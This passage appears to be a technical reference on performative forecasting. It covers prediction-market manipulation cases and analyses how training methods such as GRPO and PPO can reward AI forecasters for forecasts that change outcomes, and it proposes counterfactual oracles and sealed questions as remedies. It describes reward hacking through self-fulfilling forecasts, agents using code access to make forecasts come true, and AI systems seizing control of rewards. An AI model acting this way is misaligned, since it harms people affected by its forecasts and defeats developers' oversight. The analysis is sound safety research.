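People on Kalshi and Polymarket bet on which words someone would say during the October 2025 earnings call of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. At the end of the call, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been distracted by watching the market, DL News reported. He then settled the market by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". The market was worth $84,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025).

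The case is good evidence that people who control an outcome sometimes watch the odds on it, but weaker evidence of a performative forecast in the strict sense. Armstrong seems to have reacted to the existence of the bets, and might have read the same list whether the market gave "Web3" a 10% chance or a 90% chance. If so, the reaction function would be flat even though the market changed what happened. A developer who only checks whether a different probability would have changed the outcome would miss this kind of effect. FutureWorld's daily test includes a very similar question, which asks which of 22 words and phrases, including "Banana", will be said on Google's next earnings call.

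Other cases involve changes to the record of an event rather than to the event itself. Polymarket had a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025, and settled it using an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map briefly showed a Russian advance that had not happened. The advance disappeared from the map after the bet resolved. Bettors had put $1.3 million into the market, and the long-shot winners stood to make as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*.

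Part of this story is still in dispute. ISW (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" but did not mention betting. It dated the edit to the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, while 404 Media put the apparent capture just before 10:48 UTC on the 15th, around half a day earlier. ISW removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November. A source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW did not confirm this. Nobody has publicly established why the map was changed, whether by the researcher or by someone else.

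Whatever the motive for the edit, a training run that takes its answers from Polymarket would record that Russia had captured the town. A model that had correctly given this a 1% chance would receive a Brier loss of 0.98, while one that had foreseen the edit would receive almost none. Anyone who can alter the record can therefore alter the reward. ISW had never agreed to settle bets and told 404 Media that it strongly objected to this use of its maps. The owner of a source may not know that anyone is relying on it, and so may have no reason to guard it especially well.

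A forecaster may be able to influence even a weather result by tampering with the sensor that records it. On 15 April 2026, a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded a brief jump in temperature that local meteorologists said could not have been natural. One Polymarket user had bet $119 that the day's high would pass the equivalent of 64°F, and made a profit of $21,398. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that no other weather station in the area recorded the jump, and that the bet was 20 times the user's usual size. People online suggested that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The French weather service inspected the sensor and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with a data system, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge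 in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Police had not announced a culprit when these reports appeared. Polymarket switched to a sensor at a different airport.

The answer to FutureWorld's question about the temperature in Dallas also depends on a reading. The forecast can't affect the weather there, but things other than the weather can change the answer.

The most thorough evidence comes from a market on the price of Bitcoin. Polymarket's five-minute contract pays $1 if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who holds the contract can try to win by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the window closes. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds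 of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was much larger when the bet was nearly even and a small push could decide it. Part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, as one would expect if traders were pushing the price temporarily rather than reacting to news.

They then selected the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600. When late trading in these windows went against a side that had a 90–100% chance of winning just before the close, that side lost 34% of the time. In normal windows, such a side lost 1% of the time. Only 821 of the roughly 243,000 accounts that traded the contract met the researchers' definition of a manipulator, and they made $8.2 million in the unusual windows. The definition relies on profits, so it may include some traders who were merely lucky.

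In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, soon using the average over the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. A group of 921 accounts that the researchers had classed as manipulators made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Choosing accounts for their past profits exaggerates any later fall, because some of those profits came from luck. But the burst of trading at the close also largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer decided outcomes.

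Training runs can use this remedy too. A question is harder to influence if it concerns a monthly average rather than a single reading, or if several independent sources can settle it rather than one web page. The size of the betting market is a poor guide to the risk. In the median window, people traded about $105,000 worth of Polymarket's contracts and $3.15 million worth of Bitcoin on Binance, yet the Polymarket contracts still disturbed the Bitcoin market.

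Bets can also spread through a market by imitation. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit organisation, found 152 accounts that had made $8 million on military questions with a win rate of 97.2%. This looks like inside information, which lets traders foresee events without causing them. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) reports that the collective's co-founder, David Szakonyi, also warned that large traders and bots often copy unusual bets. A forecasting agent that trades could therefore move a price by more than its own money would. In August 2026 the Thai news site Bangkokbiznews reported that the media, investors and voters increasingly refer to prediction markets, and that experts think a few hundred dollars can be enough to steer one.

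### The standing of AI forecasters

None of those cases involved an AI forecaster. A language model's published forecast can change what people do only if they see it and take it seriously, and they now have better reasons to take it seriously. In the summer of 2026, two AI systems, one of them built by Mantic, became the first to beat every human forecaster in the Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting competition. They finished ahead of more than 600 people.

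Mantic also wants to make far more forecasts than people could. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026) includes a chart of 100,000 forecasts by Mantic's agent. They cover the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of every company in the S&P 500, both if each of 50 political and economic scenarios happens and if it does not. Investors, lenders and the companies' managers all have an interest in these forecasts. Because Mantic trained the agent on past questions, its reward could not have depended on how these people react. It could if Mantic waited for the 2027 results and used them to reward the same forecasts, because the forecasts would have been public for a year or more while the questions were still open.

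A forecaster that wins a competition deserves attention, but winning is weak evidence of how many people act on its forecasts. Xu and colleagues accept that published forecasts can influence outcomes in areas such as financial markets, but conclude that existing evaluations have not yet established such effects. Some of these evaluations replay historical prices, which cannot react to the forecasts, and results from live markets are not yet available. For now, the claim that AI forecasts change events rests on how people respond to other forecasts they trust.

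A developer also can't measure the effect once and assume it will stay the same. A model's forecast may barely change a bank's chance of failing while nobody has heard of the model, but change it a lot after the model has won a well-known competition. If training works, it improves the model's record, which attracts more readers and makes the next round of live training riskier.

### Rewarding a model for predicting its next forecast

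FutureWorld keeps the wait short by asking only about the next day, but many questions that people care about take longer. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, point out that rewards often take weeks or months to arrive. They also checked 150 rollouts on 30 open Polymarket questions for mistakes such as overstating the evidence. The rollouts with mistakes predicted the correct outcome about as often as those without. They left outcomes out of the reward.

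In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Arun proposes recursive forecasting, which splits one distant forecast into a chain of near ones and uses the actual outcome only to score the last one. Suppose an election is twelve weeks away. This week the model predicts what probability it will give next week, and a week later the developer rewards it for how close it came. This repeats every week until the last forecast, which the developer scores against the election result.

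The method relies on the fact that, under a squared-error score, the best prediction of next week's forecast is its expected value. If a poll next week is equally likely to move the model's election forecast to 70% or 40%, the model should forecast 55% today. That is also the right probability for the election, given what the model knows today. The last forecast should equal the expected result, the one before should equal the expected last forecast, and so on back to the first week. Without the final comparison with the actual result, the forecasts could agree on any number.

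Arun intends this mainly as a way to get honest answers from a capable model that cares only about scoring well in the near future. Such a model might put little effort into a forecast that nobody could check for three months, or say whatever looks good today. The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard technique in which a program updates each estimate towards the next one. Arun argues for the method but reports no experiment.

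Small biases can build up along the chain. Suppose the model is slightly biased toward optimism, as if it received an extra 0.02 × *p* on top of its squared-error reward. Its best forecast is then 0.01 above the value it expects next week. That expected value already includes next week's bias, so over twelve steps the first forecast ends up 12 percentage points too high. Arun notes that the growth is linear with the Brier loss but exponential with the log score. In practice, training should counteract the bias, because the reward penalizes the error at every biased step. A lack of knowledge, about elections for example, does less damage than bias because it adds its error only once, however long the chain is.

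The model also has to believe that the developer will carry out the scoring, and the developer has to keep control of the scoring until the end. If the model expects other AI systems to have seized control of the rewards by then, it may forecast whatever it thinks those systems would reward. Tampering with the measurements is a separate worry, and it can happen without any AI, as the Paris temperature sensor shows. Arun recommends the method mainly for events that will resolve well before a takeover could happen.

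Arun also says that recursive forecasting doesn't solve the problem of forecasts that affect their outcomes. If the weekly forecasts are public and voters respond to them, the model may have an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, as it would under any forecasting scheme. Arun thinks it would be hard to shape the world just by answering the same question repeatedly, but more feasible if the forecasts are very influential. The problem could become much harder if the AI also acts in the world between forecasts. Restricting it to forecasting would help, but if the gaps between forecasts are long, the developer would give up a lot of useful work.

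The weekly rewards may even make some kinds of influence easier. Under an ordinary outcome reward, the model would have to affect an election three months away to gain reward through influence, but in the chain a published forecast only has to shift the polls or market prices that the model will read next week. A forecast can also affect the next one without being published. If the developer includes last week's forecast in this week's prompt, the model may stay close to it by default, and last week's forecast will then score well because it was repeated. An ideal forecaster would ignore the old number unless it contained useful information, because its own reward depends on what comes next. A developer who doubts that the model is ideal can leave earlier forecasts out of the prompt, and should also keep them off any website that the model can search.

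## Working out what the reward favours when a forecast can change its outcome

Suppose a model forecasts whether a bank will fail within three months, the developer publishes the forecast, and depositors read it before the program computes the reward. The model can then get a higher reward by influencing the outcome. Whether training teaches it to do so depends on how strongly depositors react and on how the program turns rewards into updates. For the same bank and the same Brier loss, the model settles on an accurate forecast under one update method and learns to say that failure is certain under another.

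### A second way to lower the loss

When an event has a true chance *q*, the expected Brier loss of a forecast *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). If publishing the forecast makes the chance *f*(*p*), the loss becomes

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The first term rewards accuracy and is zero for a self-consistent forecast. The second rewards certainty, falling from 0.25 when the outcome has a 50% chance to zero when it is certain. A published forecast can change the second term, and the forecaster may gain by giving up some accuracy to lower it.

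Let the bank's reaction function be *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.6*p*. A forecast of 0% leaves a 30% chance of failure, and each 10-point increase in the forecast adds 6 points to that chance. This reaction is strong to make the effect easy to see, and is not an estimate for any real bank. The expected loss is then 0.30 − 0.20*p*², which keeps falling as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Accuracy term | Certainty term | Expected Brier loss |
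|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.0900 | 0.2100 | 0.3000 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.2400 | 0.2500 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 90% | 84% | 0.0036 | 0.1344 | 0.1380 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |

Only a forecast of 75% is self-consistent. A forecaster who always says 100% is 10 percentage points above the resulting failure rate, yet has little more than half the loss of one who says 75%. Out of 100 such banks, 90 fail when the forecast is 100%, compared with 75 when it is 75%. Choosing between the two forecasters by score would therefore favour the one whose forecasts cause 15 more failures.

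The reward can also favour a forecast that makes failure less likely. For a healthier bank with *f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.6*p*, the self-consistent forecast is 25%, but the best-scoring one is 0%, which reduces the chance of failure to 10%. That forecast would be good for depositors, but the model would get exactly the same reward for it as for the forecast that ruins the first bank.

### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

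Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt named these two kinds of answer in 2020. A prediction is performatively stable if no other prediction would do better under the conditions it has created. A forecast of 75% is stable for this bank because it makes the chance of failure 75%, and at that chance no other forecast has a lower expected loss. A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when its own effect on the outcome is counted. For this bank, the optimal forecast is 100%. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true belief gets the best expected score. When such a rule is applied to a single probability, the stable forecasts are the self-consistent ones.

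Their simplest example is a biased coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. For a reaction function with a constant slope *s*, the result implies that the optimal forecast is (1 − *s*)/(1 − 2*s*) times as far from 50% as the stable one, provided that *s* is below one half and the formula gives a forecast between 0% and 100%. If the stable forecast is 75% and the slope is 0.2, the optimal forecast is 83%, which raises the chance of failure from 75% to 77%. With the same stable forecast and a slope of one third or more, the optimal forecast is 100%.

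With a slope of 0.2, the gain is also very small: the expected loss falls only from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Individual outcomes vary so much by chance that an evaluator would need around 30,000 published forecasts of each kind to tell these averages apart at two standard errors. For the bank with a slope of 0.6, about 70 of each would be enough. A weak reaction therefore produces a training signal that is hard to distinguish from noise, though a very long run might still drift toward the forecasts with lower expected loss.

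Kehrenberg and colleagues' survey describes the optimal point as typically the more desirable goal, because it has the lowest loss. That makes sense for a company that wants accurate estimates of driving times and doesn't mind shifting some traffic to get them. It is a bad goal for the bank, where the loss falls only because failure becomes more certain. The survey also explains why the optimum is harder to find than a stable point. A developer can check whether 75% is stable by publishing it for many similar banks and counting the failures. To establish that 100% is optimal, the developer must also know how depositors would react to every other forecast. This offers some protection, because a model can't learn that extreme forecasts earn more reward until it has made some in public. But reinforcement learning works by trying varied answers, so the model may well make some extreme forecasts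 during training.

### Why changing the scoring rule doesn't help much

The problem also arises with other scoring rules. Near a self-consistent forecast, a small move barely reduces accuracy, because the accuracy term is a square and is flat at its lowest point. The gain in certainty is roughly proportional to the move. When the bank's forecast rises from 75% to 76%, the accuracy term rises by 0.000016 and the certainty term falls by 0.003, almost two hundred times as much. The incentive to move disappears only if the reaction function is flat at that point or if the scoring rule does not reward a slightly more certain outcome there. For the Brier loss, the second exception applies at exactly 50%.

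Oesterheld and colleagues formalised this reasoning in two theorems. First, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a reaction function for which that forecast is the only self-consistent one but another forecast scores better. The function's slope can be below 1, so that changing the forecast shifts the outcome's probability by a smaller amount. Second, if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, then with probability one no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both self-consistent and score-maximising.

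They also derived a limit on how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier loss, the gap between this forecast and the probability it produces is at most the slope times the forecast's distance from 50%. A slope of 0.4 allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points. In their simulations with straight-line reaction functions, the worst cases reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes the gap shrank again, because a forecast that moves the outcome almost one for one comes close to making itself true. Similarly, in the bank example the limit is 30 points, but the best-scoring forecast is only 10 points off. Good calibration on published forecasts is therefore not evidence that they have little influence.

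The best-scoring forecasts had similar errors on questions with more outcomes. The researchers simulated five-outcome questions with random linear reactions to the forecast, and 948 of their 1,000 runs finished. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 away from the self-consistent forecast, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

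For yes-or-no questions, a developer who knows an upper limit on the slope can partly solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to construct a scoring rule that keeps the gap as small as desired by making the penalty for a small error grow exponentially with the probability. With the bank's slope, a rule of this type that kept the gap to one percentage point would penalise a small error about 22,000 times as heavily when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained on it would have almost no incentive to forecast events with even odds accurately. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule that keeps the gap this small has a similar imbalance. For questions with three or more outcomes, they proved that no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small gap. When reactions are weak, the remaining error is at least proportional to their strength.

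### What the update holds fixed

The calculations so far show which forecast earns the best score. Training doesn't necessarily lead the model to that forecast, and some common procedures move the model away from it.

One such procedure is to retrain on past results. Suppose a company publishes a 50% forecast for many similar banks, and 60% of them fail. It trains its next model to match that rate and publishes 60%, after which 66% fail. The next forecasts are 66% and 69.6%, and after ten rounds the company publishes 74.8%. A company that began at 100% would next publish 90% and then 84%, moving towards the same level of 75%. Each round of training takes the recorded outcomes as fixed, so it doesn't reward a model for having changed them. Perdomo and three co-authors proved that such retraining converges on a stable point if outcomes react mildly enough to the forecasts and the loss function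 is suitably curved. Training on resolved questions works the same way when the outcomes reflect an earlier model's published forecasts.

Small steps give the same answer if the program can adjust the forecast *p* directly. With the outcome *y* held fixed, the slope of the loss (*p* − *y*)² with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *y*). Over many banks this slope averages 2(*p* − *f*(*p*)), so the adjustments stop only where the forecast *p* equals the resulting chance *f*(*p*).

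A stable forecast can still be harmful. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts the chance of a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent. Repeated retraining ends at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above, so the reward doesn't steer the choice between them. A forecaster that maximised its score would choose neither. Under the Brier loss, 10% and 90% both have an expected loss of 0.09, but a forecast of 100% raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and has an expected loss of only 0.054.

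Language models normally write their forecasts as text, and the program trains them using a reward for each piece of text instead of adjusting the number directly. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, make a rollout more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds some baseline. Suppose the program samples one rollout per bank, the developer publishes each one, and the baseline is the average reward over all the banks. If half the rollouts forecast 75% and half forecast 100%, their average rewards are −0.1875 and −0.10. The baseline is about −0.144, so repeated updates make "100%" more likely and "75%" less likely until nearly every forecast is 100%.

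Unlike in retraining, each reward includes the effect of publishing that particular rollout. It is enough that the model occasionally forecasts 100% and the developer publishes that forecast. The model doesn't need a plan or even a concept of influence, and nobody has to specify in the program how depositors react.

### Rollouts that share one outcome

Forecasting runs usually sample several rollouts per question, as *FutureWorld* does, and score them all against the same outcome. This changes the incentive considerably. The calculation below is original to this reference.

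Suppose a group has four rollouts, the developer publishes one of them, and the chance of failure becomes *q*. A rollout that forecasts *p* then has an expected loss of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term, which shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain, is the same for all four rollouts, including the three that nobody read. It cancels when a group-relative update subtracts the group's average reward, so the update does not favour the published rollout for having made the outcome more certain.

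A published rollout can still score better than the others in its group by moving the probability of the outcome away from their forecasts. If three rollouts forecast a 75% chance of failure and the developer publishes a fourth that forecasts 100%, the chance of failure rises to 90%. The other three forecasts are now 15 points too low. Each has an expected loss of 0.1125, compared with 0.10 for the published rollout, which is an advantage of 0.0125. Without the comparison within the group, forecasting 100% instead of 75% would gain 0.0875, so comparing rollouts that share an outcome removes six sevenths of that gain.

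More generally, let the siblings stay at the self-consistent forecast while the published rollout deviates from it by *e*. The chance of the event moves by *se*, where *s* is again the slope. The published rollout then misses the new chance by (1 − *s*)*e* and its siblings miss it by *se*, so its expected lead is

(*se*)² − ((1 − *s*)*e*)² = (2*s* − 1)*e*².

Deviating is rewarded only if the slope is above one half. The reward is the same in either direction because *e* is squared. If the published rollout's forecast is 50%, the chance of failure falls to 60%, and the rollout again leads by 0.0125. The bank's outcome is now less certain, and the rollout's own loss has risen from 0.1875 to 0.25, but it is still rewarded because it is compared with its siblings, whose losses are even higher.

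That result assumes that the developer publishes the deviating rollout. Usually all the rollouts come from the same model and the same prompt, so the model has no way to know which one people will read. If the developer picks one of *G* rollouts at random, the deviating rollout moves the outcome with probability 1/*G*. Otherwise it is just wrong by *e*. Its expected lead becomes (2*s*/*G* − 1)*e*², and the result is the same if the developer publishes the average of all *G* forecasts. This is negative whenever the slope *s* is below 1 and there are at least two rollouts. For the bank with four rollouts, a forecast of 100% now earns 0.044 less on average than a forecast of 75%.

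The update also pulls the group towards 75% when it starts elsewhere. If all the rollouts forecast *p* and one deviates by a small amount *e*, its reward exceeds the others' by approximately 2*e*(*f*(*p*) − *p*). This is positive when the deviation is towards *f*(*p*), the resulting chance. So with a random choice or an average, group-relative training behaves much like retraining and can settle on a self-consistent forecast, even though it is a policy-gradient method.

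Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) support the calculation with a more general theorem in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. It covers rewards that depend on the other rollouts in the group, such as a bonus for giving different answers. When the program subtracts the average without rescaling, the expected update counts a rollout's effect on its siblings' total reward with a weight of −1/(*G* − 1). A rollout therefore gains from lowering its siblings' rewards, while a reward shared by the whole group cancels entirely. To check the theory, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on small tasks, and all 12 runs for which they had an exact prediction ended very close to it. None of their experiments involved forecasts that could affect events, so only the algebra supports applying the result to published forecasts. Rubi Hudson's zero-sum scoring for competing forecasters,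 covered in a later section, has a similar form.

### Where the comparison gives less protection

The slope of *f* measures only the effect of the published number, but a rollout may influence the outcome in other ways. For example, an alarming explanation printed beside a bank forecast could easily have a larger effect than the number. If a rollout's forecast differs from its siblings' by *e*, and the rollout moves the chance of the event by *d* in the same direction, its lead is 2*ed* − *e*², which is positive whenever *d* is more than half of *e*.

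Agents' access to tools matters even more. Suppose three agents give a software release a 75% chance, while a fourth says 100% and uses its access to the code to raise the chance to 95%. The fourth agent's expected score is then 0.0375 better than the others'. Publishing forecasts at random, or keeping them all secret, doesn't remove this gain, because the agent has changed the code itself. Group comparison is therefore a reasonable partial safeguard when agents can influence outcomes only through published forecasts, but a poor one when they can act directly.

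The safeguard also depends on the rollouts sharing an outcome. If a developer uses simulated people to answer questions such as whether they will regret a decision, each rollout may have its own simulated reader and its own answer. The certainty term then differs between rollouts, so subtracting the group's average no longer cancels it. With the bank's reaction function, the full gain of 0.0875 returns. A developer should therefore check what each rollout's outcome depends on, as well as which algorithm the run uses.

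Other training methods use a different baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each rollout with that prediction. The network predicts without seeing the outcome, so the baseline does not cancel the reward gained when an influential forecast makes the outcome more certain. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found PPO about as well calibrated as two group-based methods on outcomes that the model could not affect. The methods create different incentives on published forecasts, though a developer might conclude from such a test that they are interchangeable.

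Gao and colleagues propose a correction, Team-GRPO, that credits each rollout with its effect on the whole group's reward. It suits its intended tasks, where developers want a varied set of answers, but for published forecasts it would bring back the certainty incentive. If the developer publishes the average of the four bank forecasts, moving one rollout from 75% to 100% lowers the group's total loss by 0.031. Team-GRPO would therefore encourage this move, which ordinary group comparison discourages.

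Developers can also restore the incentive outside the training update, through how they choose which model to keep. A company might publish forecasts from several versions of a model, each for a different set of banks, and keep the version with the lowest average loss. Each version is scored only on its own banks, whose outcomes its forecasts can change, so this selection favours the version that forecasts 100%, whatever method trained it.

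### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Most developers of forecasting models leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With the division, the scoring rule no longer favours honest probabilities, even when nobody reads the forecasts, because the standard deviation depends on which outcome occurred.

In this example, a bank's true chance of failure is 75%, and four unpublished forecasts put it at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the bank fails, the losses range from 0.01 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.057. If it survives, they range from 0.36 to 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.168. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives differences in loss about a third as much weight when the bank survives as when it fails. As a result, the confident forecasts lose most of the penalty that should discourage them. The table shows the average advantage, which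 the update uses to make a rollout more or less likely.

| Forecast | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.01 | −0.80 |
| 70% | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| 80% | +0.01 | +0.37 |
| 90% | −0.01 | +0.51 |

The update favours the two forecasts closest to 75% without the division, but favours 90% most with it. According to Ye and colleagues' formula for large groups, the distorted update pushes the model towards roughly the forecast that would be right if the true chance were 90%.

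The distortion can reinforce itself. Bereket and Leskovec show that as forecasts move further above 50%, the rewards spread out more when the event doesn't happen than when it does, which further weakens the penalty for overconfidence. They demonstrated this with 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and a minimal model that chose a number from 1% to 99%. When trained with the log score and the division, the model ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

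They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B, training it to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, with rewards based on real laboratory results. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who monitored only that share would have missed the problem.

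Ye and colleagues show that, on questions with several outcomes, the division can cause overconfidence, flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another, depending on the spread of rewards under each. In their forecasting runs, it worsened the probability scores but left the accuracy of the top answer largely unchanged. Turtel and colleagues had similarly explained that, on binary questions, the division dampens the rare, large losses from which a model learns caution.

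Publication can hide part of this damage. If the bank's true chance of failure were 75% regardless of what anyone published, a 99% forecast would be 24 points too high. With the reaction function *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.6*p*, publishing 99% raises the chance of failure to 89.4%, so the forecast looks only 9.6 points too high.

The division also removes the protection that comes from comparing rollouts that share an outcome. When three of four rollouts agree, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 if its reward is higher than theirs and −1.73 if it is lower, regardless of the size of the difference. A rollout that forecasts 100% when the others forecast 75% gets the higher reward whenever the bank fails. Its average advantage is +0.87 if nobody reads the forecast, and +1.39 if the developer publishes it and the chance of failure rises to 90%. Without the division, these averages would be −0.047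 and +0.009.

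## Scoring only forecasts that nobody has read

Comparing rollouts that share an outcome removes only part of the incentive to influence events, and dividing by the spread of rewards can bring it back. A more direct remedy is to reward only forecasts that never reach readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed this for a hypothetical superintelligent oracle, and a developer can adapt it to live training by choosing at random which forecasts to withhold and score, then storing those securely. The drawbacks are that some forecasts stay unpublished and that the model learns to predict what happens when nobody reads its forecast.

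### The counterfactual oracle

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, a user asks for the value of some quantity *F*, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle produces an answer *o*. With a small probability, an "erasure" then occurs and nobody ever sees the answer. Instead, an automatic system stores it, waits for the true value and gives the oracle a reward *S*(*F*, *o*) according to a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before people read its answer.

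The reward is therefore *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle can be rewarded only after an erasure, so its best answer is the one that scores best when nobody reads it. An unread answer can't affect *F*, as proper scoring rules require, so the oracle does best by reporting the expected value of *F* given an erasure.

Take the bank from the previous section, where publishing a forecast *p* makes the chance of failure 0.3 + 0.6*p*, and suppose that the chance is 40% if no forecast appears. After an erasure, a forecast of 40% has an expected Brier loss of 0.24 and a forecast of 100% has one of 0.60. A forecast of 100% is now the worst answer, although it was the best when the developer published and scored every forecast. Erasing 1% of forecasts instead of 10% doesn't change this ranking, because a lower rate shrinks all the expected rewards in the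 same proportion.

The oracle must not be able to influence or predict the draw. A forecast that people read gets a reward of 0. If erased forecasts are scored by negative Brier loss, almost any score is worse than 0, so an oracle that could influence the draw would try to avoid erasure. An oracle that could only predict the draw would have no reason to be accurate when people were going to read its forecast.

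Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased before anyone read it, the company made a fixed profit. Otherwise it made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a company with a fixed profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned only from the erased predictions. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not, because it was predicting the profit each company would have made if nobody had read the prediction.

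### Cutting the path from answer to reward

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams to explain why the design works. Arrows run from causes to effects, and special nodes mark the system's decision and its reward. For an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the world to the reward. So the system can increase its reward by giving an answer that changes the world.

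A counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it never has both an incentive to influence events through that answer and a way to do so. In a causal diagram, keeping the answer unread removes the arrow from the answer to the world. If people do read the answer, the reward is fixed at 0, which removes the arrows into the reward.

They also proved that a system can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to its reward. A developer can use such a diagram to rule out an incentive, but a remaining chain shows only that an incentive is possible. The conclusion also depends on the diagram being accurate. If a forecasting agent can edit files, the diagram needs another arrow from the agent's actions to the world, and an erasure does not remove that arrow.

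*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), a second paper from the same group, represents the oracle's situation with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual world, but the reward depends on the other copy, where nobody reads it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes building that second copy inside the system. The oracle works out which answer would be most accurate if its users saw a blank screen, then shows them that answer. Users get every answer because answers are erased only in the oracle's model of the world.

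Holtman acknowledges that the real screen is never blank, so the system has no direct record of what happens when it is. Holtman suggests learning from times when people received answers to unrelated questions, which would have told them as little about this question as a blank screen. For the bank, that means studying banks about which nobody published a forecast. The proposal suits a system with a separate world model that its designers can edit. Language models trained on outcome rewards have no such component, and an instruction to "assume that nobody reads this" gives the training program nothing to check the forecast against. The original design provides that check by erasing forecasts at random.

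### A familiar training method

Wei Dai (2019) argued in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that this design amounts to a fairly ordinary way of training a model. The system answers a stream of questions, and a random draw picks some of them as training examples. The correct answers to those come from a process that the system's output cannot influence. People may look at the question while they establish the correct answer, as long as they don't see the system's answer. "Erasure" means that the draw has picked the current question for training. Armstrong reached a compatible conclusion in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), showing that the idea also works for a sequence predictor with no reward function.

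In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano proposes waiting until the system has responded to an example before deciding, by a random draw, whether it counts for training. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't tell training cases from real ones, so good behaviour in one should carry over to the other. Christiano was thinking of tasks that people have to grade by hand, where grading everything would cost too much. With forecasts, events supply the grades for free, and the drawback is having to keep the answers from readers.

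The comparison with supervised learning holds for the final probability, which a program scores by its squared error, but not for the rest of a modern rollout. Reinforcement learning also strengthens the searches and other actions that preceded the forecast, and these take effect before anyone draws lots.

### Sealing questions in a live run

A sealed forecast is one that no person or system acts on before the question resolves. A developer who wants to publish most of a model's forecasts and still train on live questions could proceed as follows:

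1. Group the day's questions by event, so that "Will the bank fail by June?" and "Will the bank need a rescue by June?" go into the draw together.
2. Have the model forecast every question, and store the rollouts where nobody can read them.
3. Draw a lot for each group, using a random source that the model cannot see, and seal the chosen groups.
4. Publish the forecasts in the other groups, and never use their scores for training.
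5. Keep each sealed group closed until its event resolves, including any forecasts that later versions of the model make about it.
6. Score the sealed rollouts and update the model on those alone.

The fourth step covers more than the reward. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar rule for Scientist AI, a proposed non-agentic forecaster. The rule forbids rewarding the model for the consequences of its published predictions, and it also forbids choosing between saved versions of the model by their errors after deployment. Observed consequences may still be included in the data for a later training run, as ordinary observations. For a model trained on outcome rewards, it is safer to leave out questions about those consequences, along with any forecast that an earlier model published.

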